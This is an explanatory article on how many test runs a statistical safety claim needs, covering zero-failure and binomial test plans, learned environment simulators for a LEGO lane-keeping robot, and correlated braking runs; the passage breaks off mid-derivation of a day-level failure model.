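# How many test runs a safety claim needs when the environment varies

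## What a safety claim says and how many clean runs it takes

Statistical safety testing means running a machine repeatedly, counting how often it meets a safety goal, and using that count to draw a conclusion about future runs. Engineers use it for robots, cars and driving software because they can seldom prove such systems safe from their design alone. The mathematics is older than these machines, and mechanical and electrical engineers also use it to show that parts will last. Doctors use it to judge the risk of complications they have not yet seen.

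A run, or trial, is one execution of the system under stated conditions, from start to a recorded outcome. The success probability is the share of runs, over the whole environment the claim covers, in which the system meets its goal. A tester observes only a count, such as 59 successes in 59 runs, and many different success probabilities could have produced that count. The tester uses statistics to decide which of those probabilities the count makes implausible.

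### The four parts of a safety claim

Suppose a small wheeled robot follows a painted lane around a warehouse, and its builder wants to say that it stays in the lane. As a safety claim, that sentence needs four parts:

- a goal: during one lap, the robot's greatest distance from the lane centre stays under 20 cm
- an environment: this warehouse, with the floors, lighting and starting positions of an ordinary working year
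- a required success probability: at least 95% of laps meet the goal
- a confidence level: 95%

The warehouse robot's goal should include finishing the lap as well as staying in its lane. Otherwise, a robot that never moves from the start line would pass. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test procedure for learned controllers whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect. The procedure counts a run as a failure if the system either misses its task or breaks a safety limit.

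People misread the confidence level more often than any other part of a safety claim. It equals one minus the greatest chance that the test procedure accepts a system that does not meet the claim. If the claim is a success probability of at least 95%, stated at 95% confidence, a robot that falls short by any amount has at most a 5% chance of passing. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) gives a short proof. The tester computes a limit that is wrong at most 5% of the time and accepts the robot only when the limit satisfies the requirement, so a false acceptance can happen only when the limit is wrong. The 5% describes the procedure over many imagined repetitions, not the probability that this particular robot is bad.

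### The zero-failure rule

The simplest plan is a zero-failure test, which a system passes only if every one of a fixed number of runs succeeds. Write p for the required success probability, n for the number of runs and α for one minus the confidence level. Consider a robot that sits right at the boundary, with success probability p. If its runs are independent, all n of them succeed with probability p^n. The tester wants that to be rare:

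p^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ln p ≤ ln α. Because ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln α / ln p

For the warehouse robot, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.95 is −0.0513, so n must be at least 58.4, which rounds up to 59 laps. A robot below the boundary passes even less often, so the 5% cap holds for every robot the test is meant to keep out.

| Required success probability | Clean runs at 90% confidence | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
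|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In this table, raising the required success probability adds far more runs than raising the confidence level. For a claim of 95% success probability at 95% confidence, raising the confidence to 99% takes about half as many runs again. Raising the success probability to 99% instead takes five times as many, and going on to 99.9% takes another ten times as many. Falk and Meeker (2023) report in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing Attribute and Variables Demonstration Test Planning* that fatigue tests of heart valve components most commonly aim at a 90% claim with 95% confidence, which requires 29 units. That is a modest claim for an implanted heart valve part, though testers can make it more meaningful by straining the parts harder than a body would.

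At 95% confidence, n clean runs put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure probability, so 300 clean laps put it at about 1%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. This shortcut for the 95% column, called the rule of three, works because ln p is nearly −(1 − p) when p is close to 1, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the rule to the statistician Hanley and urged surgeons to apply it, when n is above 30, to any complication rate reported as zero.

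*Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) derives the same formula as c = 1 − p^n and describes the confidence c as the probability that the actual reliability is at least p, as many engineers do. Strictly, a probability about one particular robot requires a starting assumption about how reliable such robots are, and prior evidence would inform that assumption. In this simple case the two readings nearly agree. A tester who starts out treating every success probability as equally likely, and then sees 59 clean laps, ends with a 95.4% probability that the robot meets the 95% claim.

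### When some runs fail

A test need not demand perfection. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) defines a test plan as a pair of numbers, the runs n and the greatest number of failures c that still counts as a pass. The chance that a boundary robot passes is then the chance of c failures or fewer, and the tester again wants it to be at most α:

Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)^i p^(n − i) ≤ α, summing over i from 0 to c

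Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With c = 0 the sum has a single term, p^n, and the zero-failure rule comes back. For larger c there is no tidy formula for n, and a computer searches for the smallest value that works. At 95% confidence the results are these:

| Required success probability | No failures | At most one failure | At most two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
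| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The same calculation can be reversed to find the lowest success probability that the data do not rule out, given n runs and some number of failures. Statisticians call this the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, limit, after the two people who published it in 1934. It is worth using instead of the interval in most introductory textbooks, which is the observed success rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After a clean record that standard error is zero, so the textbook interval has no width, whether the tester made 59 laps or three. GS and colleagues call such approximations unsafe for reliability guarantees because they cover the true value much less often than they should when the success probability is near 0 or 1.

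Each additional failure adds slightly fewer laps to the number required than the one before. For the 95% claim, the first adds 34 laps, the second 31 and the third 29. GS and colleagues extend the calculation to 100 failures, at 90% confidence. A system with that many failures can still support a 95% claim, but it needs at least 2,275 runs, which means an observed failure rate of no more than about 4.4%.

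The tester has to choose n and c before the first lap. Suppose the plan was 59 clean laps, one lap fails, and the tester carries on to 93 because the table allows one failure there. Both numbers are correct on their own, but a robot at exactly 95% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. GS and colleagues suggest adding runs only while a pass still looks feasible. That is a sensible way to save effort, but the exact limit assumes a fixed n, so a tester who wants to stop early or carry on needs a sequential test with its own error control.

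### What the usual numbers of runs support

Most people make a round number of runs and then work out what they can claim, instead of choosing n to suit a claim. Solving p^n = α for p gives the lower limit on the success probability, p = α^(1/n). At 95% confidence, this limit is 74.1% for 10 clean runs, 90.5% for 30, 94.2% for 50 and 97.0% for 100. Joshi tabulates these limits along with those for records that include failures. With one failure, the limit is 90.9% for 50 runs and 95.3% for 100.

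Thirty clean laps are about half of what the warehouse robot needs for its 95% claim, and fifty are still too few. A hundred laps are enough, even if the robot fails one.

*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers commonly evaluate learned robot controllers with fewer than 50 runs and report only the success rate. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) warns that such a rate can mislead, and works through a pancake-making task in which one controller succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. The observed success rate is 83%, but the exact lower limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is about 62%.

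Published limits for the same data sometimes differ, usually because one is one-sided and the other two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives a lower limit of 83.2%, while Joshi's table gives 86.1%. The survey's figure comes from a two-sided interval, in which half of the 5% error covers the possibility that the system is better than the upper limit. A safety claim concerns only the lower limit, so the one-sided figure is the right one, and the tables above use one-sided figures throughout.

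### Good systems fail these tests too

The confidence level protects the people who rely on the claim, but it doesn't protect a builder whose robot is good enough from failing the test. The chance that such a robot passes is called the test's power, and it can be surprisingly low for zero-failure tests. For example, a robot that succeeds in 99% of laps, comfortably above the claimed 95%, completes 59 laps without a failure with probability 0.99^59, or about 55%, so it fails the test about 45% of the time.

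A system can meet the claim and still be likely to fail a zero-failure test, so failing the test is weak evidence that the system is bad. To have a 90% chance of passing 59 laps, the robot would need a true success probability of about 99.8%. A builder who plans such a test is therefore relying on the system being far better than the claim requires.

Allowing failures makes a good robot more likely to pass, but the test then needs more laps. The 99% robot passes the 93-lap test, which permits one failure, about 76% of the time. With 124 laps and two failures that rises to 87%, and with 153 laps and three failures to 93%. Falk and Meeker make the same comparison for heart valve parts with a true reliability of 99%. A plan of 29 units and no failures succeeds with probability 0.747, and one of 46 units and one failure with probability 0.922. They base the confidence level on the risk to patients,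 but the manufacturer may decide how much risk to accept of a good product failing the test. That seems right, since the manufacturer pays for the extra units and bears the cost of failing.

When a system's failure rate is close to the required limit, even very large tests give unstable verdicts. GS and colleagues ran a simulated car 10,000 times in each of several noise settings and required a failure probability of at most 5%. With no added noise, one controller failed 4.60% of its runs. This put the upper limit on its failure probability at 5.10%, so it did not pass. With some noise in its steering and drive commands, it failed 4.44% of its runs, which lowered the upper limit to 4.93%, and it passed. The noise is unlikely to have made the car safer. Chance is enough to explain a difference of 16 failures in 10,000 runs, and the verdict changed because the 5% threshold happened to lie between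 the two upper limits.

### What a measured margin adds

In a pass-or-fail test, a lap in which the robot strays at most 5 cm from the lane centre counts the same as one in which it strays 19.9 cm. If the tester instead records the greatest distance on each lap and assumes a shape for the distribution of those distances, the test can need far fewer runs.

If the distances follow a normal distribution, the tester computes their mean, adds k standard deviations, and passes the robot if the total is under 20 cm. Statistical tables give k, which for 20 laps at 95% confidence is 2.40 for a 95% claim and 3.30 for a 99% claim. If the 20 laps have a mean of 8 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, the totals are 15.2 cm and 17.9 cm. Both are under 20 cm, so the 20 laps support even the 99% claim, which would take 299 clean laps if the tester recorded only pass or fail.

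The calculation needs fewer laps only because it assumes a normal curve. Twenty laps contain almost no direct information about the worst lap in a hundred, so the estimate for that lap depends almost entirely on the curve. The greatest distance on a lap doesn't fit a normal curve especially well, because it cannot fall below zero and tends to have a long upper tail. A rare cause of failure is a bigger problem. Suppose a patch of dust throws the robot out of its lane on one lap in fifty. A set of twenty laps will miss the dust 67% of the time, and the calculation may then support a 99% claim for a robot that succeeds at most 98% of the time.

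Falk and Meeker face this problem with metal fatigue, where they measure the number of loading cycles before a part breaks. Their measured tests rely on a fitted distribution, such as the lognormal or the Weibull, and they advise checking the fit against earlier data before planning the test. Even in a pass-or-fail programme, they recommend raising the strain to break a few parts and learn how and where they fail. A tester could do the same with the warehouse robot by speeding it up until it leaves the lane. Those laps would not count toward the 59, but they would show whether the test can provoke the kind of failure that matters.

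The tester can also use the distances without assuming any shape for their distribution. After 59 laps, the tester can state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of laps stay within the largest distance recorded. The count is again 59 because, if fewer than 95% of laps stayed within some distance, 59 laps in a row would all do so less than 5% of the time. The same laps can now support a tighter limit. If the worst lap strayed 13 cm, the tester can claim 13 cm instead of 20.

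The limit tends to be pessimistic. Hallee and Metzroth studied this method for computer runs in nuclear safety analysis in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017). When results are normally distributed, the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 59 results averages 2.31 above it. Taking the fourth-largest of 153 results lowers that average to 1.99, and they recommended this plan for the laboratory's future safety analyses.

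Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of distances at once, so one set of runs supports statements about 10 cm, 15 cm and 20 cm together. Their method also assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but each statement is weaker than if the tester had chosen a single distance beforehand. With 50 laps at 95% confidence, the guaranteed share of laps under any given distance is about 17 percentage points below the observed share. If all 50 laps stay under 20 cm, the method supports a success probability of at least 83%, compared with 94% for a tester who chose 20 cm beforehand. The plain count is better for a claim about rare failures at a single threshold.

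### The two assumptions behind every number

All of these figures, with or without measured margins, assume that the runs are independent and come from the environment the claim describes.

Runs are independent if, once the success probability is known, the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. GS and colleagues can arrange this in a simulator by resetting it to a fresh random state before every run. Independence is harder to achieve on real equipment, and *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation among the factors that can make robot trials dependent.

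The second assumption is that the test runs meet the same conditions, in the same proportions, as the runs the claim is about. Vincent and colleagues note that this fails if the light changes between runs because the sun is setting. They also tested a robot arm that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when the other objects on the table were not red, and in 4 of 50 when one of them was. The lower limits on its success rate, at 95% confidence, were 64% and 3.5%, each valid for the conditions in which it was measured.

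Unmodelled variation can break both assumptions. It means differences in the environment that affect the outcome but that nobody measures, controls or represents in a simulator, such as how slippery the warehouse floor is. If each lap met a floor condition drawn independently at random from the working year, the arithmetic would hold exactly, and the success probability would be an average over slippery and dry laps. But testers run laps in sessions, and laps on the same afternoon share the same floor. Their outcomes therefore tend to be correlated, and 59 of them can carry much less information than 59 independent laps. Emergency braking on a single road surface is the clearest example. If the afternoon was also dry, the laps cover a narrower range of conditions than the claim does.

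Vincent and colleagues advise testers to write down, before the first run, how many runs they will make and how they will choose the starting conditions. This guards against bias from a tester's own choices, such as continuing until the results look good, but not against a floor condition that nobody thought to write down.

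## A lane-keeping robot on an uneven surface

A robot running the same software rarely follows the same path on two laps, because small differences in grip between tyre and floor change its path and it has no sensor to detect them. An engineer who wants to verify a lane-keeping goal therefore has to repeat the same field operational test, a logged run of the real system in its real environment, perhaps hundreds of times. To reduce this repetition, Shin, Shin and Bae (2022), in *Environment Imitation*, propose making only a few field tests, training a neural network on the logs to simulate the road, and running the controller against that network as many times as the statistics require.

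With this method, the warehouse robot might need three real laps and a few thousand simulated ones instead of 59 real ones. Whether the simulated laps can support the same safety claim depends on what a network can learn from so few logs.

### The loop between controller and environment

The robot in the study is a LEGO vehicle that follows the border between a white and a black area of paper. A colour sensor facing down returns 0 for the darkest surface and 100 for the brightest, so a reading of 50 means the robot is on the border. The controller turns the robot by a fixed angle to one side when the reading is above 50, and to the other side when it is below 50. As the robot moves, the sensor passes over new paper and sends the controller its next reading.

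Shin and colleagues describe this loop with two functions. The controller π turns the current reading s into an action a, and the environment δ turns the reading and the action into the next reading:

a_t = π(s_t)

s_(t+1) = δ(s_t, a_t)

The engineer already has π, since it is the software under test. δ covers everything else, including the motors, the wheels, the paper and the friction between them. The method keeps the real π and replaces δ with a network trained on the field logs.

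Nobody measured the friction, so it can influence the network only through its effect on the logged readings. The network's input is the ten most recent pairs of reading and action, which may contain some information about the friction because, on a slippery patch, the last few steering commands will have turned the robot less than usual.

Small errors can grow in this loop because the controller acts on the network's predicted reading, and the network's next prediction starts from that action. If the network predicts 51 where the real sensor would have returned 49, this controller turns the wrong way and the simulated robot drifts off the real path. Engineers call this the compounding error problem. A network can be accurate at every step and still simulate a whole run poorly.

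### Treating the environment as the expert

Imitation learning usually trains a controller from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. Shin and colleagues instead treat the environment as the expert and each field log as a demonstration. They train a network to produce the next reading from the recent history of readings and actions, and they tried three ways of training it.

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning: it adjusts the network until the predicted next reading matches the logged one at each step. Training is fast, but every input comes from a real log, so the network isn't trained to recover from its own errors.

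Generative adversarial imitation learning runs the network in a loop with the controller to generate whole traces. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated readings from logged ones, and the first network is rewarded whenever the discriminator classifies its output as logged. Training is slower and sometimes fails to converge.

The combined method adds the two training signals, which trains the network to match the logs step by step and to produce realistic traces of its own.

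Some theory supports the preference for adversarial training. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) proved that the worst-case error of behaviour cloning grows with the square of the effective length of a run, while the bound for the adversarial method grows only in proportion to it. Making runs four times longer can therefore multiply the error by sixteen with behaviour cloning and by about four with the adversarial method. They also analysed learned environments and again obtained a linear bound where earlier work had a quadratic one. But the bounds take the error on the training distribution as given, so they don't establish how large that error is after three logs.

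### What the two studies found

The 2022 study used five controller settings, with turning angles from 10° to 50°. Shin and colleagues ran 30 field tests of each setting for training. Each test lasted one second and gave 25 reading-action pairs. They then compared 100 further field tests with 100 simulated runs. Each simulated run began with the first ten pairs of a real run, and the network generated the remaining steps, about 15 of them, or 0.6 seconds.

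They scored the match on eight measures of smooth driving, such as how long the robot stayed near the lane centre and how often and how far it swung past it. After rescaling each measure to run from 0 to 1, they computed

accuracy = 1 − (1/8) Σ |real value − simulated value|

For the 30° controller, the combined method scored 98.69% with 3 training logs and 99.30% with 30. A model that ignored the controller and produced readings at random scored 82.47%, so the baseline for comparison is about 82%, not zero. The combined method still does well against that baseline, reducing the average error from 17.5 percentage points to 1.3 with 3 logs and 0.7 with 30. With 3 logs, the adversarial method alone scored 96.15%, which was worse than behaviour cloning at 97.53%. With 30 logs, it was only slightly better than behaviour cloning.

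A network trained on the 10°, 30° and 50° controllers also worked for the 20° and 40° controllers, which had contributed no training logs. With 30 logs and the combined method, it scored 97.51% and 99.53%. This may be the most useful result for a developer, who could test a new version of the software before driving it. But Shin (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Data-Driven Environment Model Generation Using Imitation Learning*, found that the learned environment was significantly less accurate for controllers outside the range of settings that the logs covered.

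Shin, Shin and Bae (2024), in *Virtual Environment Model Generation for CPS Goal Verification using Imitation Learning*, repeated the exercise with longer runs and a stricter comparison. (CPS stands for cyber-physical system, a machine controlled by software.) They tested lane keeping in runs of about five seconds, and adaptive cruise control, in which the robot tries to stay 200 mm behind another vehicle, in runs of about ten seconds. Each function had three software versions, and they ran 50 field tests of each version. In each of five rounds, they trained networks on 20 of the 50 logs, used another 20 to select the best network, and kept the remaining 10 for comparison. Each log was used as a test in exactly one round.

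This time the network could also produce random variation. At each step it predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the simulator drew the next reading from a normal distribution with those values. The combined training method with this random output gave the best results for both functions. The second research question of the study asked how accurate the resulting simulations were, and the average errors on the safety measures were these:

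| Stand-in for the environment | Lane keeping: error in greatest distance from lane centre | Cruise control: error in closest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random readings | 6.04 mm | 86.07 mm |
| Polynomial regression | 2.37 mm | 28.34 mm |
| Random forest | 1.66 mm | 18.77 mm |
| Environment imitation | 1.19 mm | 10.49 mm |

Shin and colleagues' third question was how few training logs are enough. They reduced the number from 20 to one and found that environment imitation with a single log matched the real outcomes about as well as the two regression methods did with 20.

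Real tests of this robot are quick enough that nobody needs a substitute. Shin collected 6,250 field logs for the thesis, 50 for each of 125 combinations of settings, in about 100 hours, or just under a minute per run. At this rate, the 59 runs for a 95% claim take about an hour and the 299 runs for a 99% claim take about five. The LEGO vehicle stands in for machines that are much harder to test in the field, and the results are of little use unless they carry over to those machines.

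### From a good match to a failure probability

A safety claim concerns the share of runs that fail, and none of these scores measures the error in that share.

The 2022 accuracy score averages over driving measures and, most likely, over runs. Suppose a slippery floor affects one run in ten and shifts every driving measure by a tenth of its range. A simulator without a slippery floor would then be off by 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, on average and would score 99%, even though the tenth of runs it misses might contain every failure.

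An error in millimetres is easier to interpret, but its effect depends on how close the runs come to the limit. Suppose the robot's greatest distance from the lane centre in each run is normally distributed with a mean of 10 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the robot fails beyond 15 mm. It then fails in 4.8% of runs. If the simulator underestimates the distance by 1.19 mm in every run, the simulated failure rate is about 2%, and if it overestimates the distance by the same amount, about 10%. An average error that is small compared with the robot can therefore change whether a claim of 95% success holds.

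The main score in the 2024 study compares whole distributions of outcomes, which is an improvement. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the simulated outcomes from the real ones, and it equals zero when the two distributions are identical. But the formula weights each outcome by how often the simulator produces it, so outcomes that occur only in the field add very little. If 10% of real runs are slippery and end far from the lane centre, and the simulator reproduces the other 90% perfectly but never generates a slippery run, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The divergence from real to simulated would be infinite. That direction seems better for a safety claim, because failures are the outcomes that a simulator trained on a few logs is most likely to lack.

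The comparison also relies on ten held-back field tests per version in each round. If a condition occurs in one run in ten on average, there is a 35% chance that ten independent runs will not include it.

### Conditions that the logs never recorded

A network cannot learn the effect of a slippery floor from logs of a dry one. If a condition is present in a share q of runs, and each log comes from an independent run, all n logs miss it with probability (1 − q)^n:

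| Share of runs with the condition | Missing from 1 log | Missing from 3 logs | Missing from 20 logs | Missing from 30 logs | Logs for a 95% chance of recording it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 12% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 36% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 82% | 74% | 299 |

The last column matches the numbers of clean runs needed in a zero-failure test at 95% confidence, because the formula is the same. An engineer who runs 59 field tests to be fairly sure of recording a condition that occurs in 5% of runs can already claim a 95% success probability directly if all 59 succeed. The learned environment therefore saves no field tests when conditions last for a whole run.

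A simulator learned from logs can also give false confidence. Suppose the floor is slippery in 10% of runs, and the robot leaves the lane in half of those runs but never on a dry floor, so its true success probability is 95%. The engineer trains a network on three logs, and 73% of the time all three come from a dry floor. If the network then reproduces the dry floor perfectly, 2,995 simulated runs will all succeed, and the engineer will conclude from the zero-failure rule, with 95% confidence, that the success probability is at least 99.9%. The chance of accepting a robot that falls short of this claim should be at most 5%, but here it is at least 73%. Simulating more runs doesn't reduce that chance, because they test the robot only in the learned environment. With 20 logs, the chance is still at least 12%.

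Without the network, the three logs support a claim of only 37% if all three runs succeed. The increase to 99.9% depends on the assumption that the network matches the world.

Three logs are too few even when one records the slippery floor, because that log makes up a third of the training data and the simulated floor may be slippery far too often. Twenty logs contain exactly two slippery runs, the right proportion, only 29% of the time. All these figures assume independent runs, so they are optimistic for logs made in a single afternoon.

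Shin and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They recommend collecting several logs of the same system because friction and other conditions vary, and they argue that the trained network will imitate the uncertainty in the logs. Their results give this some support. The regression models produced nearly the same outcome in every repeat of the test, while the spread of outcomes from environment imitation overlapped well with the spread in the field.

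That reply is convincing for disturbances that occur in every run, such as sensor noise and small local differences in friction. At 20 readings a second, a five-second log contains about 100 steps, so 20 logs contain about 2,000 examples of such disturbances. This is the best case for the method, because thousands of simulated runs could reveal a failure that comes from an unlucky series of ordinary disturbances, even if it never happened in the 20 field tests.

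Conditions that persist through a run are harder for the simulator to reproduce. It draws fresh random variation at every step, and the average of 100 independent draws has only a tenth of the spread of a single draw. A slippery floor or a weak battery shifts every step in the same direction, so its effect does not average out. Shin reports that, even after an effort to hold everything else constant, the results still changed with factors such as the remaining battery charge and the direction in which a person set the vehicle down. The ten-step history might carry such a condition forward, but only if the training logs contain examples of it.

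Shin and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested a simplified vehicle and call for trials on more complex systems. They used noisy logs but did not systematically investigate how noise affects the learned environment. In 2022 they added that a simple function from state to next state may not capture structural changes in the environment during a test. Compounding errors did not cause problems, even in runs ten times as long as the one-second tests. Their conclusion that a network trained on a few logs can replace the real environment is reasonable for comparing typical driving, but it goes beyond their evidence when the goal is to set a limit on rare failures.

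### Learned environments since 2024

Shin's publication list, which runs to 2026, contains no study of environment imitation after the 2024 article. Robot-arm researchers now use the same idea in what they call world models, networks that predict what a robot's cameras will show after each action. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran robot controllers inside a video-generating network and had a second AI model judge from the video whether each attempt succeeded. The simulated runs preserved the controllers' ranking, although realistic contact with objects remained difficult.

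Most of this work judges a simulator by the correlation between real and predicted success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes this correlation its central quantity. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), it reached 0.983 for six controllers that each attempted the same 90 sessions, and in *PlayWorld* (2026) it was 0.877, from 20 real and 50 simulated runs per controller. Correlation is a sensible measure for choosing between controllers, but it helps little with a safety claim, because a simulator that overstated every success rate by ten percentage points would still have a correlation of 1.

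*ProWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success rates across 12 pairs of controller and task, but the rates themselves differed. The fitted line was y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate in percent and y the predicted one. On that line, a controller that really succeeds 20% of the time would have a predicted rate of about 27%, and one that never fails would have a predicted rate of 92.5%. Predicted rates would therefore need to be corrected before they could support a claim of 95% success.

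Before the developers added recordings of failures to the training data, the overstatement at the low end was worse, and the same controller would have scored about 34%. This is another case of the missing-condition problem, because the logs lacked failed attempts. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes earlier models that showed the robot completing grasps that had failed. Its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator rather than a real robot. Even the smaller error is larger than the 5% failure rate that a 95% claim allows. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that both models it compared made tasks easier than they really were, but its estimates are rough because they rely on only five real runs per task and controller.

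Newer networks still depend on what the logs cover. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) warns that a robot planning with a learned model can enter a vicious circle, in which a false prediction leads to a bad action that takes the robot further from the training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that how well simulated tests agree with real ones depends on which controllers the researchers tried. A simulator tuned on familiar controllers may give wrong results for one that reaches new situations, much as the LEGO environment was less accurate outside the range of its logs.

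*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) offers a more defensible way to combine the two kinds of run. The tester simulates a large set of starting environments, picks some of them at random, and makes real trials in those as well. In its simplest form, the estimate is

success probability ≈ average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result)

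with the second average taken over the paired trials only. That term corrects the simulator's bias, and the confidence interval includes the uncertainty in the correction. If the simulator predicts individual trials well, the differences are small and the tester can reach a given precision with fewer real trials than usual.

The simulator saves fewer real trials when the claim is about rare failures. If simulator and robot agree in all 59 paired trials, then under the zero-failure rule, they could still disagree in up to 5% of runs. If all the simulated runs succeed, a tester relying only on that agreement can claim a success probability of 95%, which the 59 real trials would have supported without the simulator.

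## Emergency braking when many runs share one road surface

Those 59 real trials support a 95% claim only if they are independent, and runs on one road surface in one afternoon rarely are. The outcome of emergency braking depends largely on the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the greatest braking force to the weight on the tyres. A higher μ gives a shorter stop.

### Sixty clean runs on six days

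Consider a constructed example. A car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, towards an obstacle and begins full braking 15 m before it. The braking force is μ times the car's weight, and over the braking distance d it has to absorb all of the car's kinetic energy:

μmgd = ½mv²

The mass m cancels, which leaves

d = v²/(2μg)

where g is 9.81 m/s². The car needs about 10.9 m at a friction coefficient of 0.9, 14.0 m at 0.7 and 19.7 m at 0.5. It stops in time only if friction is above about 0.66. At 0.5 it is still moving at about 24 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

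The tester makes ten runs on each of six days, and the car stops in time in all 60. By the zero-failure rule, 60 independent clean runs put a 95% upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate, which is just enough to claim that the car stops in time in at least 95% of runs.

Suppose that friction stays the same all day and changes only overnight. The car then either stops in all ten of a day's runs or hits the obstacle in all ten, so the 60 runs contain only six independent observations. The upper limit on the share of bad days is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, and it would be the same with a hundred runs a day. To support the 95% claim, the tester would need 59 good days.

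The calculation assumes that the tester drew the days at random from all the days the claim covers. If the days come from one dry week in June, even six is too high, because neighbouring days share their weather.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a similar miscount, one of the errors that a project found in its own evaluation of a network that simulates a walking robot. The project had treated 3,200 overlapping trajectories as independent when they came from only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the 3,200 accounted for 92.6% of the total error, and all of that error came from two short stretches of data that the evaluation had sampled repeatedly. The project now reports the number of independent units beside every interval.

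### When runs on the same day are only partly alike

Friction is seldom perfectly constant for a day. Tyres warm up, a damp patch dries, and the car brakes on a slightly different strip of road each time. The intraclass correlation, ρ, describes how alike the runs in a test session are. It is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same session, and it equals the share of the total variance that lies between sessions:

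ρ = (variance between sessions) / (variance between sessions + variance within sessions)

At ρ = 0 the runs are independent, and at ρ = 1 each session amounts to one run. If each session has m runs and the total is n, the variance of the observed failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, traces to the statistician Kish. The m − 1 is there because each run has m − 1 companions in its session. Dividing by the design effect gives the effective number of runs, the number of independent runs that would estimate the failure rate equally well:

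effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 60 runs in sessions of ten with a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective number of runs is about 16. Using 16 instead of 60 in the zero-failure rule raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 4.9% to about 17%. Even at ρ = 0.1, the effective number is only about 32.

Extra runs in the same session soon add little. The effective number of runs stays below the number of sessions divided by ρ, however large m is, so at ρ = 0.3 six days are always worth fewer than 20 independent runs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's ratings of AI answers, where the number of ratings required grows without limit as the correlation approaches the ceiling. To reach an effective 59 runs at ρ = 0.3, a tester with 18 days would need 138 runs a day, or 2,484 in all. With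 20 days, 18 runs a day would be enough, and with 30 days, four a day would be enough.

The tester can't estimate ρ from 60 passes, because identical outcomes have no variance. Stopping distances vary, so the tester can estimate their correlation instead. If the distances are roughly normal, this correlation is higher than that of the pass-or-fail outcomes, so it is a cautious substitute for ρ.

*The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* (Medlin, Haman and colleagues, 2019) recommends a model of this kind for military tests. Each measurement is the sum of an overall average, a deviation shared by all measurements that day, and a deviation of its own. The paper's example, as summarised by Mobility Engineering Tech, is an airborne radar that has to locate ships to within 250 m. The plan provides six days of data over a month, and errors on the same day are similar because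 of the sea and air conditions.

The model separates the two kinds of variation, but six days are too few to measure the variation between days precisely. Even with unlimited runs on each day and normally distributed day effects, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those effects runs from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. A tester who relies on an estimated ρ should therefore repeat the calculation with a larger value.

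### Why the effective number is only approximate

The effective number comes from a variance formula and measures how precisely the runs estimate an average. A zero-failure test depends instead on the chance that every run succeeds, which can differ between two cars with the same average failure rate and the same ρ.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves this for repeated attempts at a security task. The same mathematics applies to braking if a failed run takes the place of a successful attempt. The proof compares two ways the success rate could vary from task to task, which correspond to two ways the car's failure rate could vary from day to day.

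One is the beta-binomial model. Each day has its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given that probability, the day's runs are independent. If q is the average failure rate, the beta distribution has the parameters

a = q(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − q)(1/ρ − 1)

and the chance that a day of m runs is clean is

(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1))

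Raising this to the sixth power gives the chance of six clean days. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, that chance falls to 5% when q is 11.2%, so 11.2% is the upper limit on the failure rate.

In the other model, the car never fails on some days, and on all remaining days it fails at one common rate, r = q + ρ(1 − q). The chance of a clean day is then

1 − (q/r)(1 − (1 − r)^m)

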